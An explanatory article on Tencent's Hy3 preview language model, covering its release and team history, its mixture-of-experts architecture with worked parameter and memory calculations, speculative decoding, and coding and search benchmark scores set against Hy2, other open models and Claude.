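# Hy3 preview: Tencent's 295-billion-parameter open-weight language model

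## What Hy3 preview is and where it came from

Hy3 preview is a large language model from Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging service WeChat. Like other large language models, it writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Tencent intended it for practical work such as writing software, searching the web and handling office documents. It has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them at a time. It is open-weight, which means that people outside the company can download the model. Tencent released this early version on 23 April 2026 to get feedback from users before the official release in July.

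A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers a model uses to turn the text it receives into a prediction. Training sets their values. More parameters give a model more room for facts and patterns but also make it more expensive to run, so Tencent quotes two figures. Hy3 preview is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". The model has 295 billion parameters in total, of which 21 billion are active, meaning they are used to process any one piece of text.

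Those pieces, called tokens, are often short words or parts of longer ones, and companies charge for model use by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents and whatever the model has written so far. Hy3 preview has a window of about 256,000 tokens. That is roughly 190,000 English words, or a couple of long novels, since four tokens are usually estimated to equal three words.

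Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor the attempts that earned a higher reward.

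An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Its scaffold is the software that gives it the tools and feeds the results back. Tencent reported at the launch that Hy3 preview had powered agent workflows of up to 495 steps for real users, but the figure doesn't show how often workflows of that length succeed. Developers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Model makers know the popular benchmarks in advance and can tune a model to them, so a high score may overstate how well the model does on work it wasn't tuned for.

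### What Tencent released

Tencent launched Hy3 preview on 23 April. It gives that date for the release of the weights on the model card that accompanies the download, and Tencent (2026) repeated the date in July when announcing the finished version. Caixin's *Tencent Unveils New AI Model to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) also appeared on the evening of the 23rd. The English-language press release, in which Tencent (2026) announced that it had launched the model "today", is dated 24 April.

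Tencent released two versions of the model. Hy3 preview is the instruct model, which has been post-trained to follow instructions. Hy3 preview-Base is the base model, from before post-training. Few people would want to chat with it, but other developers can post-train it themselves, and researchers can use it to see how strong the model was before Tencent trained it to act as an assistant. Both versions are on Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode, three sites that host models and code. "Open-weight" describes the release more exactly than Tencent's own term, "open source", because Tencent published the parameters, with code for running and fine-tuning them, under a licence it wrote itself.

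Tencent describes the instruct model as combining fast and slow thinking. Developers choose whether the model answers directly, which is the default, or first writes out a chain of reasoning at low or high effort.

Hy3 preview is too large to run on an ordinary computer, so most developers use it through an API, which lets a program send text to a model on someone else's servers and get the answer back. Tencent offered an API on TokenHub, its cloud business's model service. It also listed the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through a single account, and made it free there for two weeks.

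At launch, Tencent also added Hy3 preview to its own products, including the chatbot Yuanbao, the coding tool CodeBuddy, the office agent WorkBuddy, the knowledge-base app ima, the messaging service QQ and Tencent Docs. Yuanbao had until then run mainly on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, and Caixin reported that Tencent would now switch the chatbot to its in-house model. According to the machine-written digest that accompanies the Caixin story, the research firm QuestMobile counted 57 million monthly users for Yuanbao in March, compared with 345 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 166 million for Alibaba's Qianwen.

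### Hy2 and the change of name

Hy3 preview replaced Hy2 as Tencent's flagship model. Hy2, released on 5 December 2025, is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 406 billion total and 32 billion active parameters and a context window of 256,000 tokens. It came in a Think version for reasoning problems and an Instruct version for direct answers. Gülen (2025), in *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters*, reported that its reinforcement learning based rewards on both objective checks, such as those possible for mathematics problems with known answers, and human judgements of the model's responses. Tencent sold access to Hy2 through its cloud API and used it in Yuanbao and ima, as TechNode also noted. At the time, Tencent said only that it planned to open-source related technologies and models.

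Hy3 preview has about 27 per cent fewer total parameters than Hy2 and about a third fewer active ones, with a context window of the same length. Any improvement over Hy2 at coding and search therefore did not come from making the model larger.

The names can be confusing because Tencent changed them gradually. Its models used to be called Hunyuan (混元), and the company still uses that name in China. Tencent's post about the December model called it "Tencent HY 2.0", while most of the press called it Hunyuan 2.0. In March 2026, Tencent called the next model HY 3.0 in its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), and Caixin called it Hunyuan 3.0 in *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026). A month later, Tencent released it as Hy3 preview. By July, Tencent was writing "Tencent Hunyuan (now known as Tencent Hy)".

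### The reorganisation and Yao Shunyu

Between Hy2 and Hy3 preview, Tencent reorganized its AI work and put a new person in charge of it. In December 2025 it set up three units, for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data computing platform. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) links the overhaul to the rapid growth of rivals such as Doubao, and reports that Tencent had been recruiting AI researchers aggressively, at premium pay, since late 2024.

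The most prominent of those recruits was Yao Shunyu (also known as Vinces Yao), a 28-year-old former researcher at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 December Tencent announced his appointment as chief AI scientist, reporting to the company's president, Martin Lau. He also became head of the large language model and AI infrastructure departments, which put the design of the models and the systems for training them under one person. In that role he reports to Lu Shan, who runs Tencent's Technology Engineering Group, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

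Yao's earlier research was on agents. He proposed ReAct, a method in which a model reasons in words before it acts, and Caixin also links him to SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. A version of it, SWE-bench Verified, is among the benchmarks Tencent chose to demonstrate Hy3 preview's coding ability. Yao has nonetheless urged the field to care less about benchmarks and more about useful products.

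Hy2 came out twelve days before Tencent announced Yao's appointment, so Pandaily's description of it as one of the early results of the reorganisation is doubtful. Hy3 preview is the better test of the new arrangement. The Star's *Tencent unveils AI model in high-stakes test for OpenAI hire* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described the launch as the company's first high-stakes test in the AI race since it hired Yao.

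The consolidation continued while Yao's teams worked on the model. Tencent announced in an internal notice on 20 March 2026 that it would disband its AI Lab, a research unit dating from 2016, and keep only the centre for collaboration with universities. Some of the staff moved to Yao's language-model team, as Caixin reported in *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). They arrived about five weeks before the launch, probably too late to shape much of Hy3 preview. In July Tencent merged the language-model teams with its multimodal teams, whose models handle images and sound as well as text. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) names Yao as the head of the combined department.

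### The rebuild and its three aims

Under Yao, Tencent rebuilt its infrastructure for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and Hy3 preview was the first model trained on it. Sources disagree about when the rebuild began. Tencent's April press release dated it to February 2026, but in July the company gave the start as late January. In the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, 김 (2026), *텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개…코딩·에이전트 성능 강화*, wrote that Yao began it straight after taking up his post, which would mean December or soon after. The digest attached to Caixin's March story puts the start of a wider restructuring, including work on data quality and training infrastructure, in the second half of 2025. That digest is weak evidence because it is machine-written and gets the year of Tencent's earnings call wrong.

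Tencent's two dates are close together, and by either one the company went from starting the rebuild to releasing a model in about three months. Some form of the model existed before the release, because Tencent praised the "increasing intelligence" of HY 3.0 in its annual results on 18 March. Three months is very quick for building both new infrastructure and a new model, so some of the preparation, such as gathering and cleaning text, probably began before the official start.

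Tencent set three aims for the rebuild:

- **Broad capability.** The model should be good at reasoning, at understanding long documents, at following instructions and at using tools, without trading one for another. An agent needs all of these in the same job. If it reasons well but loses an instruction it read an hour ago, the job fails.
- **Evaluation beyond public leaderboards.** Tencent wanted tests that would show what the model can really do. It built two benchmarks, CL-bench and CL-bench-Life, out of situations in its own business, and wrote internal test sets for software work. It also gave the model recent examinations, among them the spring 2026 qualifying exam for doctoral students in mathematics at a Tsinghua University college.
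- **Low cost.** Tencent's engineers were to design the model together with the software that runs it, with commercial use in mind, so that each answer would be cheap to produce.

김 describes much the same programme, reporting that Yao told his teams to avoid lopsided gains in particular areas, optimising only for benchmark scores, and using too much computing power.

Tencent's aim for evaluation is the hardest to judge from outside. Its use of fresh exams and tests drawn from real work is sound in that these are harder to train for than a famous benchmark. But a company that writes its own tests also decides what they measure, and outsiders have to trust Tencent's account of the internal ones. Tencent also still emphasizes public benchmarks. The April press release has a heading about topping them, and the standard ones take up much of the model card.

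Tencent's reasons for wanting to keep costs down are easier to see. It was about to put the model into products with millions of users, where it would have to pay for any tokens it could not charge for. According to Caixin's digest, it was also short of the chips that such models run on, with fewer Nvidia processors than its domestic peers needed or owned. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), published in August, shows that capital expenditure has since risen steeply, to 52.8 billion yuan for April to June 2026 from 19.1 billion a year before. Most of it went on computing equipment, data centres and property.

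### From Hy2 to Hy4

Hy3 preview was Tencent's newest flagship for less than eleven weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Tencent releases Hy2 |
| 17 December 2025 | Tencent announces Yao Shunyu as chief AI scientist |
| Late January or February 2026 | The rebuild of the training infrastructure begins |
| 18 March 2026 | Tencent announces that its next model will launch in April |
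| 23 April 2026 | Tencent releases Hy3 preview |
| 6 July 2026 | Tencent releases the full Hy3 |
| 28 August 2026 | Tencent releases Hy4 preview |
| 4 November 2026 | Tencent launches Hy4 |
| 20 November 2026 | Tencent releases the weights of Hy4 |

The full Hy3 has the same architecture and size as the preview, with more post-training. Hy4 preview is much larger. According to Tencent (2026), it has 770 billion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters, and a context window of more than a million tokens. Tencent (2026) made Hy4 itself available in November, before releasing its weights. It promised the weights in "the coming days", along with system cards, in which a developer describes a model and its testing. Tencent released the weights sixteen days after the launch, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

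## How the model uses 21 billion of its 295 billion parameters at a time

Hy3 preview is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. It represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vector through 80 layers in turn, each of which changes it a little. The experts are only one part of each layer except the first, which has none, but together they hold more than 97 per cent of the model's parameters.

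The code that runs the model is public, so anyone can check the model's dimensions. Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026), the documentation for the model in the Transformers software library, lists them. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, uses the same ones, and so does Tencent's script for further training. Transformers and vLLM both default to a context window of 131,072 tokens, half of what Tencent advertises, but vLLM's *Hy3 Usage Guide* gives 262,144 for the full Hy3, which runs on the same model code. The default is probably a placeholder that the model's own configuration file overrides.

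### One token's path through the network

A program called a tokenizer first splits the input text, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 120,832. Each token has its own row of 4,096 numbers in an embedding table, and that row is the token's starting vector.

Every layer then changes the vector in two steps. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "is" comes to reflect that the sentence is about France and a capital. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from the early layers can reach the last one.

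The feed-forward network in the first layer is dense, meaning every token uses all of it. Each of the other 79 layers instead has 192 routed experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert that every token uses. NVIDIA's *Hy3 (HunyuanLarge)* describes the same layout.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector for "is" into 120,832 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, very likely "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Tencent recommends a temperature of 0.9, which favors likely tokens slightly more than the unadjusted probabilities do.

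### Attention and the memory it needs

In the attention step, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. For the token at position $t$:

$$\text{result}_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{128})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{128})}$$

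The product $q_t\cdot k_s$ measures how well the query and key match, and the weights $a_{ts}$ add up to 1. Each layer does this in 64 parallel units called heads, whose queries, keys and values have 128 numbers each. One head might link a pronoun to its noun while another finds the opening bracket that matches a closing one.

The model rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, which makes training more stable, according to Hugging Face's documentation. It then rotates them by angles that depend on each token's position, so the match between two tokens also reflects how far apart they are. The base that sets the rotation speed is 11,158,840 in vLLM's configuration, compared with 10,000 in the original version of the method. A larger base slows the rotation, which helps keep distant positions distinct in a long document.

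The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. This cache can become very large. Hy3 preview reduces it with grouped-query attention, in which the 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, eight heads to a set. This makes the cache one-eighth the size it would be if each head had its own set. Heads in the same group can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ, but sharing keys makes them somewhat less flexible.

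For each token, the cache holds a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of eight heads in each of 80 layers. In 16-bit precision a number takes two bytes:

$$2\times 8\times 128\times 80\times 2\ \text{bytes}=327{,}680\ \text{bytes}=320\ \text{KiB}$$

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is 1,024³ bytes. At the full context of 262,144 tokens, the cache for one conversation takes up 80 GiB. If each of the 64 query heads had its own keys and values, the cache would take up 640 GiB, more than the model's parameters. Even with sharing, memory limits how many people one machine can serve, because each conversation needs its own cache. Fifty users with 32,768 tokens each would need 500 GiB in total.

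### How the router picks eight experts

Each expert is a small feed-forward network made of three matrices. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.hy_v3.state_dict_adapter*, which documents how the downloaded files store the model, gives their shapes. Two of the matrices each turn the 4,096 numbers of the token's vector into 1,536, and the third turns 1,536 numbers back into 4,096:

$$E(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big]$$

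The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number. SiLU is a function that pushes negative inputs towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the gate matrix controls how much of each of the 1,536 intermediate numbers gets through. Nobody assigns the experts subjects. Any division of labor among them develops during training, and it need not match categories a person would choose, such as French or chemistry.

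A router in each layer selects which experts process a token. For each of the 192 routed experts, it has a vector $w_i$ of 4,096 numbers and a bias $b_i$. The router works in four steps.

1. It gives every expert a score between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid function: $s_i=\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-w_i\cdot x}}$
2. It adds the biases and takes the set $T$ of the eight experts with the highest values of $s_i+b_i$.
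3. It gives each chosen expert a weight based on its original score, without the bias: $g_i=2.826\times\dfrac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in T}s_j}$
4. The layer adds the weighted outputs of the eight to the output of the shared expert: $y=E_{\text{shared}}(x)+\sum_{i\in T}g_i\,E_i(x)$

The published implementations are consistent with this procedure. *Hy3 MoE experts*, by aymous, offers faster code for the expert calculation and describes the same steps in the same order: applying the sigmoid, selecting the top eight, dividing by the sum and scaling by 2.826. Modular, which makes software for running models, uses the same scaling factor in its version. vLLM's configuration class has no default for the factor, so the value must come from the model's files.

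Because of the division in step 3, the eight weights always add up to 2.826. If the eight scores are equal, each expert has a weight of about 0.35, while the shared expert is always added at full weight. Many earlier mixture-of-experts models used softmax instead of a sigmoid, so raising one expert's score lowered all the others. With a sigmoid, the router scores each expert independently, and one expert's score affects another's weight only through the choice of the eight experts and the division of the fixed total among them.

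The bias is meant to spread tokens more evenly among the experts. Without some correction, an expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them, and so the router picks it even more often, while other experts learn almost nothing. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because a server typically divides the experts among several chips, and the chips with little to do wait for the busiest one.

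Suppose two experts are candidates for the eighth place. One has a score of 0.60 and no bias. The other has a score of 0.58 and a bias of 0.05, added because the router has been underusing it. The router chooses the second expert because its total is 0.63, but calculates its weight from the score without the bias. If the eight chosen scores add up to 5.8, the weight is 2.826 × 0.58 / 5.8, or about 0.28.

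An older way to balance the load is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty conflicts with the main aim of predicting text well. Hugging Face's implementation computes no such penalty for Hy3 preview. DeepSeek popularized the alternative with its V3 model. After each training step, it raised the bias of underused experts slightly and lowered that of overused ones. Tencent may have done the same, but the released files contain only the final biases, not the rule that produced them.

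In each layer, a router selects 8 of the 192 routed experts separately for every token, which allows about 40 trillion combinations per layer. Over all 79 layers, a token passes through 632 of the 15,168 routed experts.

### Where the 295 billion parameters are

These dimensions are enough to calculate both of Tencent's headline figures. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 1,536 entries, for a total of 18.9 million parameters. Attention uses four matrices in each layer. The query and output matrices have 4,096 × 8,192 entries each, since 64 heads of 128 numbers make 8,192, and the key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024 each. Together the four have 75.5 million parameters.

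| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 79 layers × 192 × 18.9 million | 286.29 | 11.93 |
| Shared experts | 79 × 18.9 million | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Routers | 79 × 192 × 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Attention | 80 × 75.5 million | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| Dense network in the first layer | 3 × 4,096 × 13,312 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Embedding table | 120,832 × 4,096 | 0.49 | one row |
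| Output matrix | 4,096 × 120,832 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| **Sum** | | **295.0** | **20.2** |

The total matches Tencent's figure to the nearest billion. The active count is 20.2 billion, slightly below Tencent's 21 billion. Tencent probably counted the whole embedding table as active, although a token needs only one row of it. Including the whole table gives 20.7 billion, which rounds to 21.

Attention accounts for 2 per cent of all the parameters but 30 per cent of the active ones, so making a model sparser brings diminishing savings. If Tencent had used four experts per token instead of eight, it would have halved the computation in the routed experts but cut the active parameters by only about 30 per cent.

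Using only 21 billion parameters at a time reduces computation but not memory use. Any of the experts may be needed for the next token, so all 295 billion parameters have to be in memory. At two bytes each, they take up about 590 gigabytes.

Parameter counts also leave out the work of comparing a new token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For each earlier token, the comparisons and the averaging of values take about 1.3 million multiplications (80 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2). After roughly 15,400 tokens, this work matches the multiplications required by the 20.2 billion active parameters. At the full context, it is 17 times as much. The "21 billion active" figure is therefore a fair guide to the computation needed for a short chat, but not for an agent that has been reading code for hours. Tencent changed this part of the design in the next generation.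 *Hy4 preview* describes sparse attention, in which an index selects 2,048 earlier tokens and the main attention step ignores the rest.

### Drafting a token ahead

The download includes another 3.8 billion parameters that Tencent does not count in the 295 billion. They form a multi-token prediction (MTP) layer, which is meant to speed up text generation by predicting one token further ahead than the main model.

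A model normally produces one token per pass through the network. When it serves only a few users, the chips spend much of each pass fetching parameters from memory, leaving some of their computing power unused. Handling two tokens in a pass can therefore take much less than twice as long as handling one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a predictor that needs little computation draft the next token. The main model checks the draft in the same pass in which it would have produced that token anyway.

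Hy3 preview's predictor is in effect an 81st layer. mlx-community's *Hy3-preview-MTP-4bit*, which packages the layer for Apple computers, describes how it works. The layer joins the main model's final vector and the embedding of the token just chosen into 8,192 numbers, then reduces these to 4,096. It then applies attention and its own 192 routed experts and one shared expert, and computes the final scores with the main model's output matrix. The layer's experts, attention and routing, plus the matrix that joins the inputs, total 3.75 billion parameters, in line with Tencent's figure. Each draft uses about 0.8 billion parameters, including the output matrix, or 4 per cent of what the main model uses.

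With this layer included, the model has 298.8 billion parameters, which at two bytes each should take up 598 gigabytes. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, gives the same size for the full Hy3 on Hugging Face.

The check must not change what the model writes. Let $M(v)$ be the probability that the main model gives to token $v$, and $D(v)$ the probability that the draft layer gives it. The software accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, M(v)/D(v))$, so it always accepts a token that the main model considers at least as likely as the draft layer does. If it rejects the draft, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft layer underrated, in proportion to $M(v)-D(v)$. Token $v$ then appears with probability

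$$\min(M(v),D(v))+\max(M(v)-D(v),\,0)=M(v)$$

which is what the main model would have given by itself. The overall chance of acceptance is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities:

$$p=\sum_v\min(M(v),D(v))$$

For example, if the main model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, and the draft layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

When the software rejects the draft token, the pass yields one token, the replacement. When the software accepts it, the pass yields two, because the main model has also computed the probabilities for the token after the draft. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the average is $(1-p)\times 1+p\times 2=1+p$ tokens per pass.

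mlx-community measured $p$ at about 58 per cent for Hy3 preview on a mixture of code, Chinese, reasoning and list prompts, or 1.58 tokens per pass. It used a version compressed to four bits per parameter, which may have reduced the agreement between the draft layer and the main model. *AngelSpec* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Tencent engineers, reports 80 per cent for the full Hy3 over seven benchmarks, or 1.80 tokens per pass. The two groups used different prompts and models, so the gap doesn't show that the draft layer improved between April and July.

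The layer can also draft further ahead by using its own guesses as input, but Liu and colleagues found that this worked badly with the original layer. The first drafted token was right 80 per cent of the time, the first two were both right 52 per cent of the time, and all three were right 27 per cent of the time. Tencent had trained the layer to make one prediction from correct inputs, so it had never learned to continue from its own mistakes. The launch commands on Hy3 preview's model card therefore draft only one token.

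When the engineers retrained the layer on chains of its own guesses, the figures for the second and third tokens rose to 65 and 52 per cent, and the average yield with three drafts rose from 2.58 to 2.99 tokens per pass. The yield also depends on the type of text. With the original layer, it was 3.04 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but only 2.05 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Code is easier to guess than conversation because it has fewer plausible continuations.

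Drafting increases speed less than it increases tokens per pass. In Tencent's *Hy3-A21B No-Thinking Drafters*, the full Hy3 with a retrained layer and three drafts produced text 1.6 times as fast as without drafting at four simultaneous requests, and 2.1 times as fast at 64.

The experts probably explain much of this pattern. The chips have to fetch experts from memory for drafted tokens too. If tokens chose experts at random, a pass with four requests would need about 30 of a layer's 192 routed experts without drafting, and about 95 with three drafted tokens per request. With 64 requests, it would need about 179 even without drafting, so drafts would add very little. A mixture-of-experts model therefore benefits less from speculative decoding when it handles few requests at once, whereas a dense model usually benefits more.

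### The claim of 40 per cent better efficiency

At the launch, Tencent announced a 40 per cent improvement in the efficiency of inference, which means running a trained model. It credited the fit between the architecture and the software that runs it, better use of the chips, and better quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. It did not say what it had compared the model with, or whether "efficiency" meant speed, cost or energy.

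Hy2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so Hy3 preview's 21 billion reduces the calculation per token by 34 per cent, apart from the comparisons in attention. The same amount of calculation therefore yields 52 per cent more tokens. If Tencent measured the 40 per cent gain against Hy2, the drop in parameters used per token could account for most or all of it, in which case the improvements Tencent listed would have added little. If Tencent compared two ways of running Hy3 preview, those improvements could account for the whole gain. The announcement fits either reading, so the figure is not good evidence for any particular technique.

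Tencent also reported that in its products CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, Hy3 preview cut the wait for the first token by 54 per cent and total response time by 47 per cent. These figures are closer to what users notice, but they also lack a clear baseline, because Tencent did not name the model or setup that Hy3 preview replaced.

### Why Tencent chose a smaller model

Hy3 preview has fewer total and active parameters than Hy2 and is slightly sparser, using 7.1 per cent of its parameters for each token, compared with 7.9 per cent. Most developers make their flagship models larger with each generation. *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join* (Huang, 2026) reports that Tencent chose the smaller size because it considers about 300 billion parameters the best balance between ability and efficiency. In Tencent's view, complex reasoning, understanding long texts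 and following instructions were already fully developed at that size, and doubling the investment beyond it would often add only single-digit percentage points.

The best evidence for this is a table on the model card in which Tencent compares Hy3 preview-Base with three larger base models from other Chinese developers. It covers 20 benchmarks, including these five:

| | Hy3 preview-Base | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
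|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 295 | 355 | 671 | 1,043 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 21 | 32 | 37 | 32 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.3 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 71.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 34.9 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 30.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 87.4 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 26.5 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 69.7 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

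Hy3 preview-Base scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 on 16 of the 20 benchmarks, with less than half the parameters. It leads Kimi K2, which is three and a half times its size, on eight and trails on 12. It is strongest in mathematics and some kinds of programming. It falls furthest behind Kimi K2 on the two tests of factual recall, which makes sense if a model needs parameters to store facts. Searching the web can make up for some of that, so the weakness matters less for the agent work Tencent had in mind than for a chatbot answering from memory.

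But the table cannot show that 300 billion parameters is the right size. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and the other two models from July 2025. Developers have since improved their data and training methods, which is often enough for a newer small model to beat an older large one. To isolate the effect of size, Tencent would have to train a larger model on the same data in the same way, and neither the model card nor the launch announcement reports such an experiment. Single-digit gains can also be significant. A model that improves from 75 to 80 per cent on a test fails a fifth fewer questions.

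On the day Hy3 preview launched, Huang reported that Tencent was already developing larger models. Four months later Tencent released Hy4 preview, with 2.6 times the total parameters and 2.3 times the active ones. Tencent called this its largest improvement yet between generations, and listed model size first among the three things it had scaled up, ahead of context length and training data. Because Tencent increased all three together and also did much more post-training, Hy4 preview doesn't isolate the effect of size any better than the earlier table does. Still, the improvement makes it very likely that reasoning and long-text understanding can benefit from more than 300 billion parameters.

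The savings in computing are a stronger argument for a smaller model. Tencent was short of chips, and it could serve more users on the same machines with Hy3 preview than with Hy2. A smaller model also takes less computing to train on a given amount of text, which would have helped on so short a schedule.

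## How much better it is than Hy2 at coding and search, and how far behind Claude

In Tencent's own tests, Hy3 preview is much better than Hy2 at fixing software and searching the web, but still behind Anthropic's Claude models. On SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, Hy2 scored 53.0 per cent, Hy3 preview scored 74.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8. Tencent reports its biggest gains in coding and agent work, and demonstrates them mainly with four public benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 for coding, and BrowseComp and WideSearch for search.

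### What an agent has to do in the four tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Its code is then run against tests it has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on correctly repaired code, while others pass on both and catch changes that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and there is no partial credit.

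One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the bug report, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The cause is a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the spot just before a final line break. The programmers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the end. They changed just two lines in one file, but the agent has to find those lines in a large body of code.

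Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. In each, the agent gets written instructions and a command line on a prepared machine, and has to leave the machine in the required state. In the task hf-model-inference, for example, it downloads a small language model that classifies text as positive or negative, then sets up a web service that uses the model to answer requests. A program checks only the result. The score is the share of tasks completed, often averaged over several runs.

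BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The agent gets tools for searching the web. In one sample question, it has to name a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. A second model compares the agent's answers with the reference answers, and the score is the share of answers that match.

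WideSearch, from ByteDance, has 200 tasks that call for many easy facts instead of one obscure one. LLM Stats' *WideSearch* describes it as a test of broad, parallel searching. A typical request would be for a table of every concert on a long tour, with the date, city and venue of each. The agent can find any one of these quickly, but it can also easily miss a few or fill in a wrong date. Developers usually quote a score called item F1, which compares the agent's table with a reference table cell by cell:

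$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the agent's cells that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the reference cells that the agent found. If the reference table has 100 cells and the agent fills in 80, of which 60 are correct, then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.60 and the score is 0.67. WideSearch therefore gives credit for partial answers, unlike the other three tests.

### The scores

The table also includes GLM-5 from Zhipu AI and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, two Chinese open-weight models released in early 2026. The scores for Hy2 and Hy3 preview come from Tencent, and most of the other scores come from the models' own developers. The scores in brackets come from more elaborate setups. On BrowseComp, the software clears old search results from the model's context, and on WideSearch, several agents search in parallel.

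| | Hy2 | Hy3 preview | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.0 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 23.2 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 65.4 |
| BrowseComp | 28.7 | 67.1 | 62.0 (75.9) | 60.6 (74.9) | about 84 |
| WideSearch | – | 70.2 | – | 72.7 (79.0) | 77.2 |

Hy3 preview scores 2.3 times as high as Hy2 on both Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp. It trails Claude by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.0 on WideSearch, 11.0 on Terminal-Bench and about 17 on BrowseComp.

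On SWE-bench Verified, Hy3 preview solved 17 fewer tasks than GLM-5 and 12 fewer than Kimi K2.5, although some news reports on the launch placed it above both. It also trails Kimi K2.5 on WideSearch, by 2.5 points when Kimi K2.5 works as a single agent and by 8.8 when it searches in parallel. LLM Stats ranks Kimi K2.5 by its parallel-search score.

In its model card, Tencent is more careful than those reports and calls the scores on the four benchmarks "competitive". It describes the results of its three internal coding tests, Hy-Backend, Hy-Vibe Bench and Hy-SWE Max, in much the same way, but compares the model only with other open-source ones. Competitive scores are still an achievement for a model of this size, because Kimi K2.5 has about three and a half times as many parameters. But on the published scores, Hy3 preview was not the best open-weight model for coding when it came out. The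 Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reached the same view from its own trials, reported in *实测腾讯 Hy3 正式版，这次终于赶上了AI 下半场* (2026).

### What 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified amounts to

With 500 tasks, a score of 53.0 per cent means that Hy2 solved 265. Hy3 preview solved 372, which is 107 more. That improvement can look larger or smaller depending on what one divides it by:

- 107 of all 500 tasks is 21.4 percentage points.
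- 107 compared with the 265 that Hy2 solved is a gain of 40 per cent.
- 107 compared with the 235 that Hy2 failed is a cut in failures of 46 per cent.

The failure rate probably matters most to someone deciding whether to ask the model to fix a bug. Hy3 preview fails on about a quarter of the tasks, down from almost half for Hy2.

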